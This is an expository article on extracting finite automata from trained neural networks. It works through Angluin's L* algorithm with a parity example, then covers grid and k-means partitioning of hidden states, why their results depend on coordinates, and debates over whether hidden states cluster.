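# Extracting automata from neural networks: the limits of partitioning hidden states, and methods that use only queries

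## What is automaton extraction, and what access to the network does it need?

Automaton extraction means building a finite automaton that behaves like a trained neural network. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states according to a table, and gives its answer from the state in which it stops. The network also reads strings, but it stores what it has read in a vector of real numbers, called the hidden state, and inspecting that vector does not reveal the rule the network follows. Researchers have been trying to extract automata since the early 1990s, mostly from recurrent networks (RNNs), which update their hidden state at every symbol. GRUs and LSTMs are the common types of RNN and differ in the formula for that update.

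Extraction methods fall into two main families. Partition-based methods read the network's hidden states, divide the space they occupy into regions, and treat each region as one state of the automaton. Query-only methods build the automaton from the network's outputs on chosen strings, without access to the hidden states. Some methods combine the two by building the automaton from these outputs and also partitioning the hidden states to help find strings on which the automaton is wrong.

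### Why anyone wants the automaton

The simplest reason to extract an automaton is that people can read it. For example, an automaton for the language of binary strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s needs four states and eight transitions, which fit in a four-line table. A small GRU that has learned the same language has several thousand weights.

An automaton also allows checks for which there is no practical procedure on a network. A program can decide in polynomial time whether two automata accept the same strings (Marzouk, 2020, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*), and existing model checkers can verify a property of an automaton over all its possible runs. Marzouk's long-term aim is a kind of compiler that would turn the program encoded in a network's weights into symbolic code that people can debug, but that is still some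 way off. Automata learned from ordinary running software have already exposed security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, the protocol for remote login (cases listed in Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026, *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*).

Extraction can reveal that a network has learned the wrong rule even when it makes no errors on the test set. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, trained networks on simple languages until they scored 100% on both the training and the test strings. Extraction then found strings that some of these networks misclassified. In some cases the extracted automaton was large and tangled even though the target language had a short description,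 which is itself a sign that the network had not generalised as intended.

### A network is a state machine with too many states

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string from the start state ends in an accepting state. Its language is the set of strings it accepts, and a language is regular if it is the language of some DFA.

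An acceptor, a network that accepts or rejects each string, has the same structure as a DFA. It starts from a fixed vector h₀. A function g computes the next vector from the current vector and the next symbol, and a function f labels any vector accept or reject. To classify a string, the network applies g once per symbol and then applies f to the last vector. Marzouk covers both kinds of machine with one definition, the sequential machine, which has a set of states of any kind, a start state, a transition function, and an output function from states to any set of outputs. If it has finitely many states and two outputs, it is a DFA. If it has finitely many states and any finite set of labels, it is a Moore machine. If its states are vectors of real numbers, it may be an RNN or, where each update is multiplication by a matrix, a weighted finite automaton, which assigns a number to each string.

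So extraction converts one state machine into another, and the difficulty is the number of states. Weiss and colleagues describe an acceptor as a deterministic but possibly infinite automaton. On a computer, the number of states is finite because each number is stored with finite precision, but there can still be too many to list. Fifty 32-bit numbers allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ different vectors.

A more serious worry is that the network's language may not be regular in any useful sense. Weiss and colleagues note that some recurrent architectures can count. A network that counted open brackets exactly would accept the language of balanced-bracket strings, which no DFA can recognize. Extraction could then yield only an approximation, such as an automaton that is correct up to some nesting depth.

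### States defined by behaviour

What should count as one state? John Myhill and Anil Nerode gave the standard answer in the 1950s, and it does not mention the inside of any machine. Take a language L and two strings u and v, thought of as prefixes of longer strings. A continuation z separates them if exactly one of uz and vz belongs to L. If no continuation separates them, u and v are equivalent:

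u ≡ v if and only if, for every string z, uz ∈ L exactly when vz ∈ L.

The relation sorts all strings into classes. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that L is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest DFA for L then has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states.

In the language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the prefixes 0 and 1 are not equivalent, because adding 0 to each gives 00, which belongs to the language, and 10, which does not. The prefixes 0 and 011 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so the same continuations complete both. This language has four classes, one for each combination of parities. The language of balanced brackets has infinitely many, because prefixes with different numbers of unclosed brackets need different numbers of closing brackets.

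Since the definition refers only to which strings belong to the language, two networks that accept the same language have the same classes, whatever their size, weights or architecture. If two prefixes lead the network to the same vector, they are equivalent, because all later behaviour depends only on that vector. But equivalent prefixes may well lead to different vectors. For example, a GRU trained on the parity language may hold three different vectors after the empty string, 00 and 11, although all three stand for "both counts even". A partition-based method therefore has to merge vectors that stand for the same class without merging any that stand for different classes.

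A single continuation can prove that two prefixes belong to different states, but no finite number of continuations can prove that they belong to the same state unless we already know something about the size of the machine.

### Levels of access

Methods differ in how much of the network they need to see, and it helps to separate four levels.

The minimum access is to the final label, where one submits a string and gets back accept or reject. This is enough to test whether a given continuation separates two prefixes, and the test works the same way whether the label comes from an RNN, another kind of network or ordinary software.

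Access to output probabilities gives more information about each string than access to labels alone. Most acceptors compute a score and then apply a threshold, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label. A language model gives a probability for every possible next symbol, and researchers use such outputs to extract automata that carry probabilities or other weights.

With access to the hidden state, one can read the vector after any prefix and compare two prefixes directly, without trying any continuations. The extent to which close vectors correspond to identical behaviour is an empirical question. The final level of access is to the weights, which completely determine the functions g and f and so allow mathematical analysis of the network. Marzouk uses this level to study whether any algorithm could determine if a language-model network and a weighted automaton are equivalent.

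Anyone who has the weights can compute the hidden states and outputs. Here, a "black-box" method uses only the outputs for chosen inputs, while a "white-box" method reads the hidden state or the weights. A white-box method does not necessarily need to inspect the weights. Weiss and colleagues read hidden vectors throughout their extraction, but they only run g and f and never examine how these functions work internally, so the same procedure works for both GRUs and LSTMs despite their different formulas.

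An extracted automaton is correct if its outputs match the network's, regardless of how much access the extraction method has. Deeper access to the network provides additional evidence and may make extraction faster.

### Fidelity to the network, correctness about the language

Automaton extraction involves the target language the network was meant to learn, the network itself, and the extracted automaton. Fidelity is how often the automaton agrees with the network. Correctness, in the sense that matters for training, is how often the network agrees with the target. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) gives two reasons why an extracted automaton might differ from the target. The network may have learned something else, or the extraction may have misdescribed the network. Comparing the automaton only with the target cannot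 distinguish between these explanations.

In one of their experiments, they trained transformers, which process a whole sequence through attention and have no recurrent update, to track which of three squares in a row a marker was on as 0s and 1s moved it left and right. The training sequences were 32 symbols long. On sequences of length 100, the transformers named the correct square in 95% of the last ten positions, averaged over three training runs. Extraction returned the exact three-square machine all three times. That machine agreed with the transformers on only 95% of the same positions, because it gives the correct square even where they make mistakes. Somebody who saw only the extracted machine would wrongly conclude that the transformers had learned the task perfectly.

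Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs on random languages whose smallest DFA has ten states. LSTMs with hidden size 500 made no errors on the test set, and the automata extracted from them had ten states each. LSTMs with hidden size 50 averaged only 91% accuracy. The automata extracted from these smaller networks averaged about 68 states and agreed with them on 88% of strings of length 50 or more. Most of the extra states presumably reflect real irregularities in the networks, although extraction had a 30-second limit and usually hit it, so these automata are unfinished. They are much larger than the target DFA, but they may still describe the poorly trained networks better than a ten-state automaton would.

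### How L* builds an automaton from questions

Dana Angluin published the L* algorithm in 1987, without neural networks in mind. It learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher", which is anything that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher returns its label. In an equivalence query, the learner submits its current hypothesis, a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, which is a string the hypothesis gets wrong. Angluin's definition allows any counterexample, so the learner cannot count on getting a short or especially informative one.

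L* records its results in an observation table. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a continuation, and each cell holds 1 if the prefix followed by the continuation is in the language and 0 if it is not. The prefixes consist of a set S, whose members represent states, and every string formed by adding one symbol to a member of S, which shows where the transitions lead. If two prefixes have identical rows, no continuation in the table distinguishes them. The table therefore approximates the Myhill–Nerode classes, using finitely many continuations where the definition requires all of them.

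Before L* can read an automaton off the table, the table must pass two tests.

- It is closed if the row of every one-symbol extension already occurs as the row of some member of S. If one does not, some transition leads to a state that S lacks, and L* moves that extension into S.
- It is consistent if any two members of S with the same row still have the same rows after each added symbol. If not, what looked like one state would need two different next states for the same symbol. L* then adds a column for the continuation that exposes the difference.

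A closed and consistent table defines an automaton. The automaton's states are the distinct rows in S, and its start state is the row of the empty string. Reading symbol a moves the automaton from the row of prefix s to the row of sa. A state accepts if its entry under the empty continuation is 1.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig confirm that Angluin's own running example was the language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The run below uses the counterexamples 11 and 011. Aparanji's *Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets* uses the same pair, written with the letters a and b. ε stands for the empty string.

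L* starts with ε as the only member of S and the only column. The entry for ε is 1, since zero is even. The extensions 0 and 1 both have entry 0. No string in S has this row, so the table is not closed. L* moves the string 0 into S and fills in the new extensions.

| Group | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| extension | 1 | 0 |
| extension | 00 | 1 |
| extension | 01 | 0 |

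The table is now closed and consistent, so it gives a hypothesis with two states. From the accepting state, either symbol leads to the rejecting state. From the rejecting state, 0 leads back to the accepting state and 1 leaves the state unchanged. The teacher returns the counterexample 11, which the hypothesis rejects even though it is in the language, since it contains two 1s and no 0s.

L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, here 1 and 11. The rows for 0 and 1 are now the same, but appending 0 to each gives 00, which is in the language, and 10, which is not. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the continuation 0.

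| Group | Prefix | ε | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| extension | 00 | 1 | 0 |
| extension | 01 | 0 | 0 |
| extension | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| extension | 110 | 0 | 1 |
| extension | 111 | 0 | 0 |

The three distinct rows give three states. The hypothesis now classifies 11 correctly but gives 1 and 01 the same state, since neither of the two columns separates them. They need different states, because 1 needs only one more 1 to enter the language, while 01 needs a 0 as well. This error makes the hypothesis accept 011, which contains a single 0, and the teacher returns that string as the next counterexample.

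L* adds 01 and 011 to S. The prefixes 1 and 01 still have the same row, but 11 and 011 have different rows, so the table is inconsistent again and L* adds a column for the continuation 1. The table's thirteen rows now take four different values.

| State | Prefixes with this row | ε | 0 | 1 | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Number of 0s, 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepts) | ε, 11, 00, 0110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B | C | even, even |
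| B | 0, 011, 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | D | odd, even |
| C | 1, 111, 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D | A | even, odd |
| D | 01, 10, 0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | C | B | odd, odd |

This is the smallest DFA for the language, and the teacher answers yes. The final table has 39 cells, but many cells share a string with another cell, so L* needed labels for only 27 different strings, along with three equivalence queries. The procedure doesn't refer to parity, and the last column of the table is a reader's interpretation of four rows of 0s and 1s.

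Other counterexamples would also have worked. Mascherbauer and Aichernig ran their implementation on the same language with a teacher that tried random strings. The teacher returned 11 and 101 as counterexamples, and the resulting automaton was the same.

Reid and Cao (2023) explain in *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* why L* must terminate. Each hypothesis is the smallest automaton that fits the current table. A counterexample adds a fact that contradicts the old hypothesis, so the next one must have at least one more state. No hypothesis can have more states than the smallest DFA for the target, because that DFA fits every table. If that DFA has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses. The running time is polynomial in n and in the length m of the longest counterexample, and the table has on the order of mn² cells for a fixed alphabet.

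L* keeps its set of columns closed under suffixes, so adding a column for 01 also adds one for 1. Without this rule, the hypothesis can contradict the table it was built from. Mascherbauer and Aichernig give a small example in which the language is all strings of two or more a's, S contains only ε, and the columns are ε and aa. The rows for ε and a are identical, so the table passes both tests and the hypothesis is a single rejecting state. It therefore rejects aa, although the table records aa as a member.

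### The query a network cannot answer

When the network is the teacher, answering a membership query only requires running the network on the string and reading the label. The language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s is the fifth of the seven Tomita languages, the usual test set in this field. A GRU trained on it can supply all 27 labels in the run above in a moment.

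Equivalence queries are harder to answer. A network takes only strings as input, so an equivalence query can't be put to it directly. Someone has to find a string on which the network and the automaton disagree, or establish that there is none, among infinitely many candidates. This is easy when the target is a known DFA, because a program can run both machines side by side through the finitely many reachable pairs of states. With a network there is no such finite list to check. Adriaensen and Maene call the problem generally intractable.

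A limit on the number of states would help in principle. If two DFAs with k and N states differ, they differ on some string of at most k + N − 2 symbols. Anyone who knew that the network behaved like a DFA with at most N states could therefore determine with certainty whether a k-state DFA matched it, by testing every string up to that length. But the number of such strings grows exponentially with the length, and a trained network comes with no useful value of N (the limit of 2¹⁶⁰⁰ from finite precision is far too large).

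Extraction therefore has to rely on a search that may miss counterexamples. Mascherbauer and Aichernig use computer-checked proofs to show which guarantees of L* still hold in that case. They distinguish soundness from completeness. A teacher is sound if every counterexample it returns is genuine, and complete if it accepts only correct hypotheses. Soundness is easy to ensure with a network, since one can run the network on any proposed counterexample before returning it. If the teacher is sound and the language is regular, L* always stops, and its result never has more states than the smallest DFA for that language. Here the language is the one the network accepts, including its mistakes. The result is guaranteed to be correct only if the teacher is also complete, which a search through a sample of strings cannot ensure.

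This also means that if L* stops on a wrong automaton, that automaton has too few states, because it has merged prefixes that some untried continuation would have separated. If the search in the worked example had stopped after 11, L* would have returned the three-state machine. Its table would have been closed and consistent, and the machine would have agreed with every label in it, but it would have been wrong about 011.

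## How does partitioning the hidden state produce an automaton, and why does the result depend on internals?

L* groups prefixes by how the network answers on their continuations. A partition-based method groups them by where the network's hidden vectors lie, which is quick because it needs only one run of the network per prefix, without trying continuations. But two prefixes can have nearby vectors and still get different answers on some continuation, or have distant vectors and get the same answers on all of them.

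### Cutting the space into a grid

Omlin and Giles (1996) described the procedure that most later versions build on in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks had a few hidden units, each with a value between 0 and 1, and accepted a string if the value of one particular unit was above 0.5. In trained networks, the hidden-state vectors reached by test strings tended to cluster, and Omlin and Giles supposed that the clusters corresponded to the states of an automaton. They looked for the clusters as follows.

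1. Divide the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals. This cuts the space into boxes, and each box is a region.
2. Make the region that contains the network's start vector the start state.
3. Apply each symbol to the start vector, see which region the new vector lands in, and record a transition to that region.
4. If the region is new, add it as a state. The vector that has just landed there stands for the whole region from now on. It supplies the state's label, and the search continues from it alone.
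5. If the search has been in that region before, keep the transition and discard the new vector.
6. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol, then minimise the automaton, which means merging all states that no continuation separates.

The search explores shorter strings before longer ones. In the paper's small example, a network with two hidden units and q = 3 has nine regions. The search visits only some of them, and the minimised automaton accepts exactly the binary strings without three 0s in a row.

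The search must end because the number of regions is finite, and Weiss and colleagues point out that it produces a DFA from any network and any finite partition. Even an untrained network with random weights yields one. So extracting an automaton from a network is no evidence that the network works like one.

With d hidden units there are q^d regions, so eight units with q = 2 give 256. For fifty units, which is small by current standards, the coarsest possible grid has 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. A program that examined a million of them per second would need about 36 years. The search visits only regions that some string reaches, which made the method workable on networks with eight units. This restriction helps little on larger networks. When Weiss and colleagues cut each dimension once, they got automata with tens of thousands of states for languages that need five or ten.

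The experimenter also has to choose q, which the network does not determine. Omlin and Giles trained 25 eight-unit networks on each of five training sets, all labelled by one random ten-state DFA, and extracted automata with every q from 2 to 10. Different values often gave different minimal automata from the same network, several of which classified the whole training set correctly. In one case, q = 3 recovered the ten-state target, while q = 6 and q = 8 gave two other automata that also fitted every training string but made mistakes elsewhere. They chose the smallest q whose automaton fitted the training set. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the automata chosen this way mislabelled 0.02% of random strings of length 1,000, compared with 4.41% for the other automata that fitted the training set and 4.59% for the networks.

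Those are good results for anyone who wants the grammar, but the rule selects automata for correctness about the target language rather than fidelity to the network. On strings of that length, the chosen automata must disagree with their networks about 4.6% of the time.

### Clusters in place of a grid

Most regions of a grid never contain a vector. Clustering avoids this by fitting the regions to vectors that the network produces. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with k points called centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between vectors and their centres, but may not find the minimum. Any new vector then belongs to the region of its nearest centre, so there are k regions regardless of the number of hidden units.

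Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages. They ran each network on a set of strings, collected the hidden vector after every symbol, and clustered the vectors. For each cluster and symbol, they counted how often the next vector fell in each cluster and kept only the most frequent destination as the transition. They then minimised the resulting automaton. Omlin and Giles had instead let the first vector found in a region determine its transitions. Using the most frequent destination makes the result less dependent on one possibly untypical vector, but it also discards the minority transitions, which may be the only sign that the cluster holds two different states.

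Clustering requires three choices in advance. The first is k, the number of clusters. Weiss and colleagues sampled 5,000 prefixes from the training set, ran k-means with k = 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 31, built a DFA each time, and kept the one that agreed best with the network on 1,000 test strings, which at least selects for fidelity. The second is which strings to sample, since k-means can place centres only where those strings produce vectors. The third is a measure of distance, including whether a unit that ranges over ±10 should count for more than one that ranges over ±1.

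These decisions still arise in current work. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use k-means to build transducers (automata that write output symbols as they read) for tasks such as inflecting words. They rescale every hidden unit to the same spread before clustering. They also generate artificial strings, because the training data alone would almost certainly miss some transitions.

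### Regions that are too small and regions that are too large

A partition can go wrong in two directions, and the consequences are very unequal.

Suppose first that the regions are small and clean, meaning that no region contains two reachable vectors with different futures. Two vectors have different futures if some continuation of the input would lead to different answers from them. The extracted automaton then matches the network on every string, as we can see by following both along the same string. They agree at the start. Whenever the vector representing the automaton's current region has the same future as the network's actual vector, reading one more symbol produces two new vectors that also share a future. The automaton moves to the region containing the new vector on its side, and by assumption every reachable vector in that region has the same future, including the one that represents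 it. The labels therefore continue to match, however long the string is. Any reachable vector in a region can represent it, and one true state can be spread over many regions because minimisation merges the copies.

Suppose a region contains two vectors with different futures, reached by the strings u and v, and the automaton takes both strings to that region. Then some continuation z makes the network answer differently on uz and vz. The automaton must give both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. No later step can restore the lost distinction, since minimisation only merges states and works from the finished table, in which the region is a single row.

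This suggests erring on the side of too many regions, and results with k-means support it. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks per language from different random starting vectors and extracted an automaton from each with every k from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per language. Depending on the language, between 50% and 100% of these automata made no errors on the test strings, and the average was 75%. The failures were concentrated at small k. If a small k merges two clusters that lead to different places on the same symbol, the merged cluster seems to have two next states, and a deterministic network looks non-deterministic. When k was comfortably large, the surplus clusters mostly caught a few outlying vectors, and minimisation removed them.

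This advice has limits. A larger q can put together two vectors that a smaller q kept apart, because its boxes do not always subdivide the smaller q's boxes. For example, q = 3 puts a cut at one third, but with q = 8 that point lies inside a box. Very fine partitions may also fail to give a usable automaton. At the extreme, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use no regions and count two strings as one state only if the network assigns them the same vector. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to say whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Early in training, their method gives a tree with a separate state for every training string. Later, enough vectors coincide for the automaton to become finite, although vectors for short strings can remain separate when the task does not require it. Minimisation removes these duplicates. For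 a network that counts without limit, however, no finite partition is clean, because the network has infinitely many true states.

Whether a partition is clean depends on all continuations, so it can't be determined by inspecting the partition. An easy partial check is to compare the automata extracted under different search orders. Omlin and Giles note that their result can depend on the order in which the search visits strings, because the order decides which vector represents each region. If the regions are clean, the order doesn't matter after minimisation, so if two orders give different minimal automata, at least one region is not clean. Ginn and colleagues also try to repair the partition. When the same symbol leads from vectors in one cluster to different clusters, and each destination occurs often enough, they fit a classifier that splits the original cluster. They took the idea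 from Weiss and colleagues, who split regions during extraction.

### A unit that does not matter

Clustering fails on the following small network, even though the network's behaviour is simple. It has three hidden units and accepts the language from the L* example, the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The first unit is 1 if the number of 0s so far is even and −1 if it is odd. The second does the same for the 1s. The third starts at −10, and after each symbol it is −10 if that symbol was a 0 and 10 if it was a 1. The output depends only on the first two units, and the network accepts when both are 1. An LSTM could hold these values, since its memory cells have no upper limit.

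Strings reach all eight combinations. For each combination, the table lists a string that reaches it, the true state (A to D, as named for L*), and the cluster to which k-means assigns the vector when k = 4.

| Hidden vector | A string that leads there | True state | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −10) | ε | A (accepts) | P |
| (1, −1, −10) | 100 | C | P |
| (−1, 1, −10) | 0 | B | Q |
| (−1, −1, −10) | 10 | D | Q |
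| (1, 1, 10) | 11 | A (accepts) | R |
| (1, −1, 10) | 1 | C | R |
| (−1, 1, 10) | 011 | B | T |
| (−1, −1, 10) | 01 | D | T |

The language has four states, so k = 4 looks like the ideal choice. The correct clusters would pair the two vectors of each true state, such as (1, 1, −10) with (1, 1, 10). These lie 20 apart, so each is 10 from their average, and the eight squared distances add up to 800. In the clusters P, Q, R and T, each vector is only 1 from its average, and the total is 8. If the eight vectors occur about equally often, k-means is therefore right by its own measure to prefer the second solution, and every one of its clusters mixes two true states. (There are other solutions with a total of 8, for instance one that pairs vectors by the number of 1s instead, and they mix true states as well.)

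Applying the first-vector rule to these clusters gives an automaton in which only P accepts. Minimisation reduces it to three states, and it accepts the empty string and every string that has an even number of 0s and ends in 0. It wrongly rejects 11 and wrongly accepts 100. At every length from two upwards, it disagrees with the network on exactly a quarter of strings. A majority vote would not fix this, because the two true states in each cluster turn up about equally often. A check for conflicting transitions would not help either, because the two vectors in each cluster always move to the same cluster and conflict only in their labels, in P and R.

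Raising k to 5, 6 or 7 still leaves at least one cluster with two true states. At k = 8 every vector has its own cluster, the automaton has eight states, and minimisation merges them in pairs to give the correct four. So the right k is twice the number of states in the language, and nothing in the language would tell anyone that. (The grid method with q = 2 also succeeds here, because it cuts each unit separately and the size of the third one makes no difference.)

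L* would query this network for the same 27 labels as before, get the same answers and return the same four-state automaton. The third unit never affects an output, so no query can detect it.

### The same behaviour in other coordinates

The problem in the example comes from the scale of the third unit. If we divide that unit by 100, so that it takes the values ±0.1, and adjust the update function to match, the network's output for every string stays the same. But the two vectors of each true state are now 0.2 apart, and k-means with k = 4 finds the correct clusters.

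Rescaling is one case of something much more general. Let φ be any invertible map on hidden vectors, so that each vector h has a counterpart φ(h) and one can always recover h from it. Take a network with start vector h₀, update function g and output function f, and build a second network as follows:

- its start vector is φ(h₀);
- its update function turns h′ and the symbol a into φ(g(φ⁻¹(h′), a));
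- its output function gives h′ the label f(φ⁻¹(h′)).

The second network translates its vector into the old coordinates, applies the first network's update, and translates the result into the new coordinates. After any string its hidden vector is φ of the first network's vector, so the two networks give the same label to every string. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization*, state this construction for recurrent systems in general. They also show how to reduce a system to a minimal form by dropping states that no input reaches and merging those that no continuation distinguishes, much as minimisation does for a DFA. Even this form is unique only up to an invertible map of this kind, so no single set of coordinates gives the true distances. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows the same for linear maps. Multiplying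 a network's underlying variables by any invertible matrix leaves its dynamics and outputs unchanged, so data on the dynamics and outputs cannot identify the variables.

Clustering depends on distances, which φ can change almost arbitrarily, and a grid depends on the axes, which φ can also change. For example, adding the third unit to each of the first two breaks the grid method on the three-unit network. This map is invertible, since subtracting the third unit restores the old values. The first two units now each take the values −11, −9, 9 and 11. With q = 2, a cut at zero separates −9 from 9 but leaves −11 and −9 together, so the eight vectors fall into just two regions, each of which contains all four true states. Separating −11 from −9 requires intervals narrower than 2, so q must be about 12, which gives 1,728 regions for a language with four states.

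Standardising the units first, as Ginn and colleagues do, removes differences of scale, so it would protect against a change that only stretches or shrinks individual units. Whitening goes further and also removes correlations between units, so k-means on whitened vectors gives the same clusters after any invertible linear change. Non-linear changes can still alter the clusters. Even where scale is the only problem, equalising it does not guarantee the right answer. In the three-unit network, standardising turns the eight vectors into the corners of a cube, which leaves nine equally good ways to form four clusters, only one of them correct. The third unit no longer dominates, but k-means still gives it as much weight as the other two, even though it is irrelevant.

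The argument establishes that behaviour does not determine the clusters, but not that training produces awkward coordinates. Real networks cannot use arbitrary coordinates, since φ can lead to update functions that no GRU or LSTM could compute, though the coordinates they use do vary. Van Rossem and Saxe remark that the geometry of hidden states can differ greatly between recurrent architectures trained on the same task, and that reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the algorithm. (Reordering is harmless for both grids and k-means.) *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports structurally different solutions with the same relation between input and output, after training on one task with one loss function.

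*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to make networks differ even more, by penalising a new network during training when a linear map can relate its activity to that of networks trained earlier. On a set of neuroscience tasks, the resulting networks held information in parts of the hidden-state space that changed over time, whereas ordinary networks tend to hold it at fixed points. A partition of such a network would need many regions for a single true state, one for each place where the same information might be held. These networks were deliberately trained to differ, and whether ordinary training on regular languages gives tidy clusters is an empirical question. Partition-based methods need those clusters, but L* does not.

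### What the method needs from a network

Clustering requires access to the hidden vectors, so it cannot be used on networks available only through a commercial interface. It also needs strings that cover the states and transitions of interest. A grid search generates its own strings by trying every symbol from every state it finds, but k-means works from a sample. For tasks with unlimited inputs, Ginn and colleagues built their extra strings from short symbol sequences in the training data, up to a length of six. If no sampled string reaches a state, that state gets no cluster of its own, and later vectors that belong to it are assigned to the nearest centre.

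Finally, the vector has to be a complete state, meaning that together with the next symbols it determines everything the network does from then on. In a simple recurrent network, this is the hidden vector. In an LSTM it is the hidden vector and the memory vector together, and in a network with several recurrent layers it is the vectors of all the layers, which is how Weiss and colleagues treat them. Ginn and colleagues preferred simple recurrent networks partly because, they argued, the next hidden state in gated networks (GRUs and LSTMs) does not depend only on the current one. That is true of an LSTM's hidden vector without the memory vector, but not of the two combined, nor of a GRU, which has no separate memory. If part of the state is left out, two prefixes can have identical vectors even though the network behaves differently after them, and then no partition of those vectors is clean,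 however fine.

A transformer has no single vector of fixed size that serves as its hidden state. In the slides for the talk *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, Weiss (2021) lists a "white-box RNN" as the assumption of the extraction method that reads hidden states, but only a "black-box NN", recurrent or not, for the method that relies on random strings.

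## Do hidden states group into the states of an automaton?

Clustering algorithms use only the distances between hidden vectors, whereas a clean partition has to keep vectors with different futures apart. The two fit together if vectors that lie close together behave alike on every continuation. Stated exactly, the assumption is that there is some distance r > 0 such that, for any two vectors h and h′ that the network can reach,

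if ‖h − h′‖ < r, then for every string z, the network ends with the same label whether it reads z from h or from h′.

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) call a looser version of this the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*. Wang and colleagues restrict it to well-trained networks. Vectors with the same future need not be close, since minimisation merges duplicate states. If the assumption holds and every hidden unit stays within fixed limits, the whole space can be divided into finitely many regions narrower than r, and that partition is clean. But r may be so small that there are too many regions to list in practice.

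### Small gaps that grow

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), John Kolen objected that two vectors can start close together and end far apart. Suppose they differ by 0.001 and each symbol doubles the gap. After ten symbols the gap is 1.024, about half the range of a unit whose values run from −1 to 1. Making the regions a thousand times narrower would delay this by only about ten symbols, and strings can be any length.

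Kolen demonstrated the effect on a network with three tanh units and no input, whose output was A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, the vectors first fell on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole area the network visits. An extraction program would record transitions from one region to several others and so classify the network as non-deterministic, although every step was determined. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a non-deterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

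A growing gap matters only if it eventually changes a label. In the three-unit network described earlier, vectors 20 apart gave the same answers forever. Kolen's paper does not test any trained network, so it proves that the assumption can fail but not that it usually does.

His other objection is that the automaton depends on how the observer divides the space. For example, an observer might check a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and write *l* or *r* for the side it is on. The record consists of runs of *r* followed by runs of *l* of nearly equal length. Taken over all speeds of rotation, these runs form a context-free language that, like the language of balanced brackets, requires unlimited memory to recognize. If the observer adds a third region, *c*, to the same wheel, the runs form a language that is not even context-free.

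This second objection is weaker against acceptors, because the network's own output function determines the labels. Kolen himself defines states by their future outputs, as Myhill and Nerode did, and under that definition every clean partition of a network gives the same minimal automaton. The observer's choice matters only when some region is not clean, but such regions are hard to rule out.

### Clusters in untrained networks

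Hidden states can form visible clusters even in an untrained network, so clusters are not evidence that a network has learned an automaton. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) took an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights, and ran it on all strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small automaton with five states. The hidden vectors for each of the five states clustered together.

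This is because each symbol's update squeezes the space of hidden states into a smaller region, a different one for each symbol. Hidden states reached by strings that end in the same symbol are therefore close together, and those reached by strings that share their last two symbols are closer still. In the Reber grammar, the last two symbols determine the automaton's state, so these clusters match the automaton's states by default.

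The same tendency is a problem for other languages. Whether a string has an even number of 1s depends on the whole string, so grouping vectors by their last symbol mixes even and odd cases. In the earlier example, k-means grouped the vectors this way because the large third unit recorded only the last symbol.

### What keeps the gaps small

Wang and colleagues offered their extraction results as an answer to Kolen because they obtained correct automata from networks trained with different random starting vectors. These results suggest that extraction doesn't depend much on the choice of starting vector, but they don't show whether two nearby vectors in the same network drift apart.

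A better reply assumes that the network is robust. Ginn and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Mike Casey that a network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton. A simple argument shows why. Suppose a network still answers correctly on every continuation after any shift of its hidden vector by up to r. If two prefixes lead to vectors no more than 2r apart, the midpoint is within r of both. The network's answers from that midpoint must be correct for both prefixes, so the prefixes are equivalent. Vectors that stand for different true states are therefore more than 2r apart.

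Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, produced such networks by adding random noise inside each tanh unit during training. The tanh function is steep near 0 and almost flat near its limits of ±1, so a unit can dampen the noise only by keeping its output near a limit, which is called saturation. At an output of 0.99 the slope is about 0.02, so a small difference in the unit's input becomes about 50 times smaller in its output.

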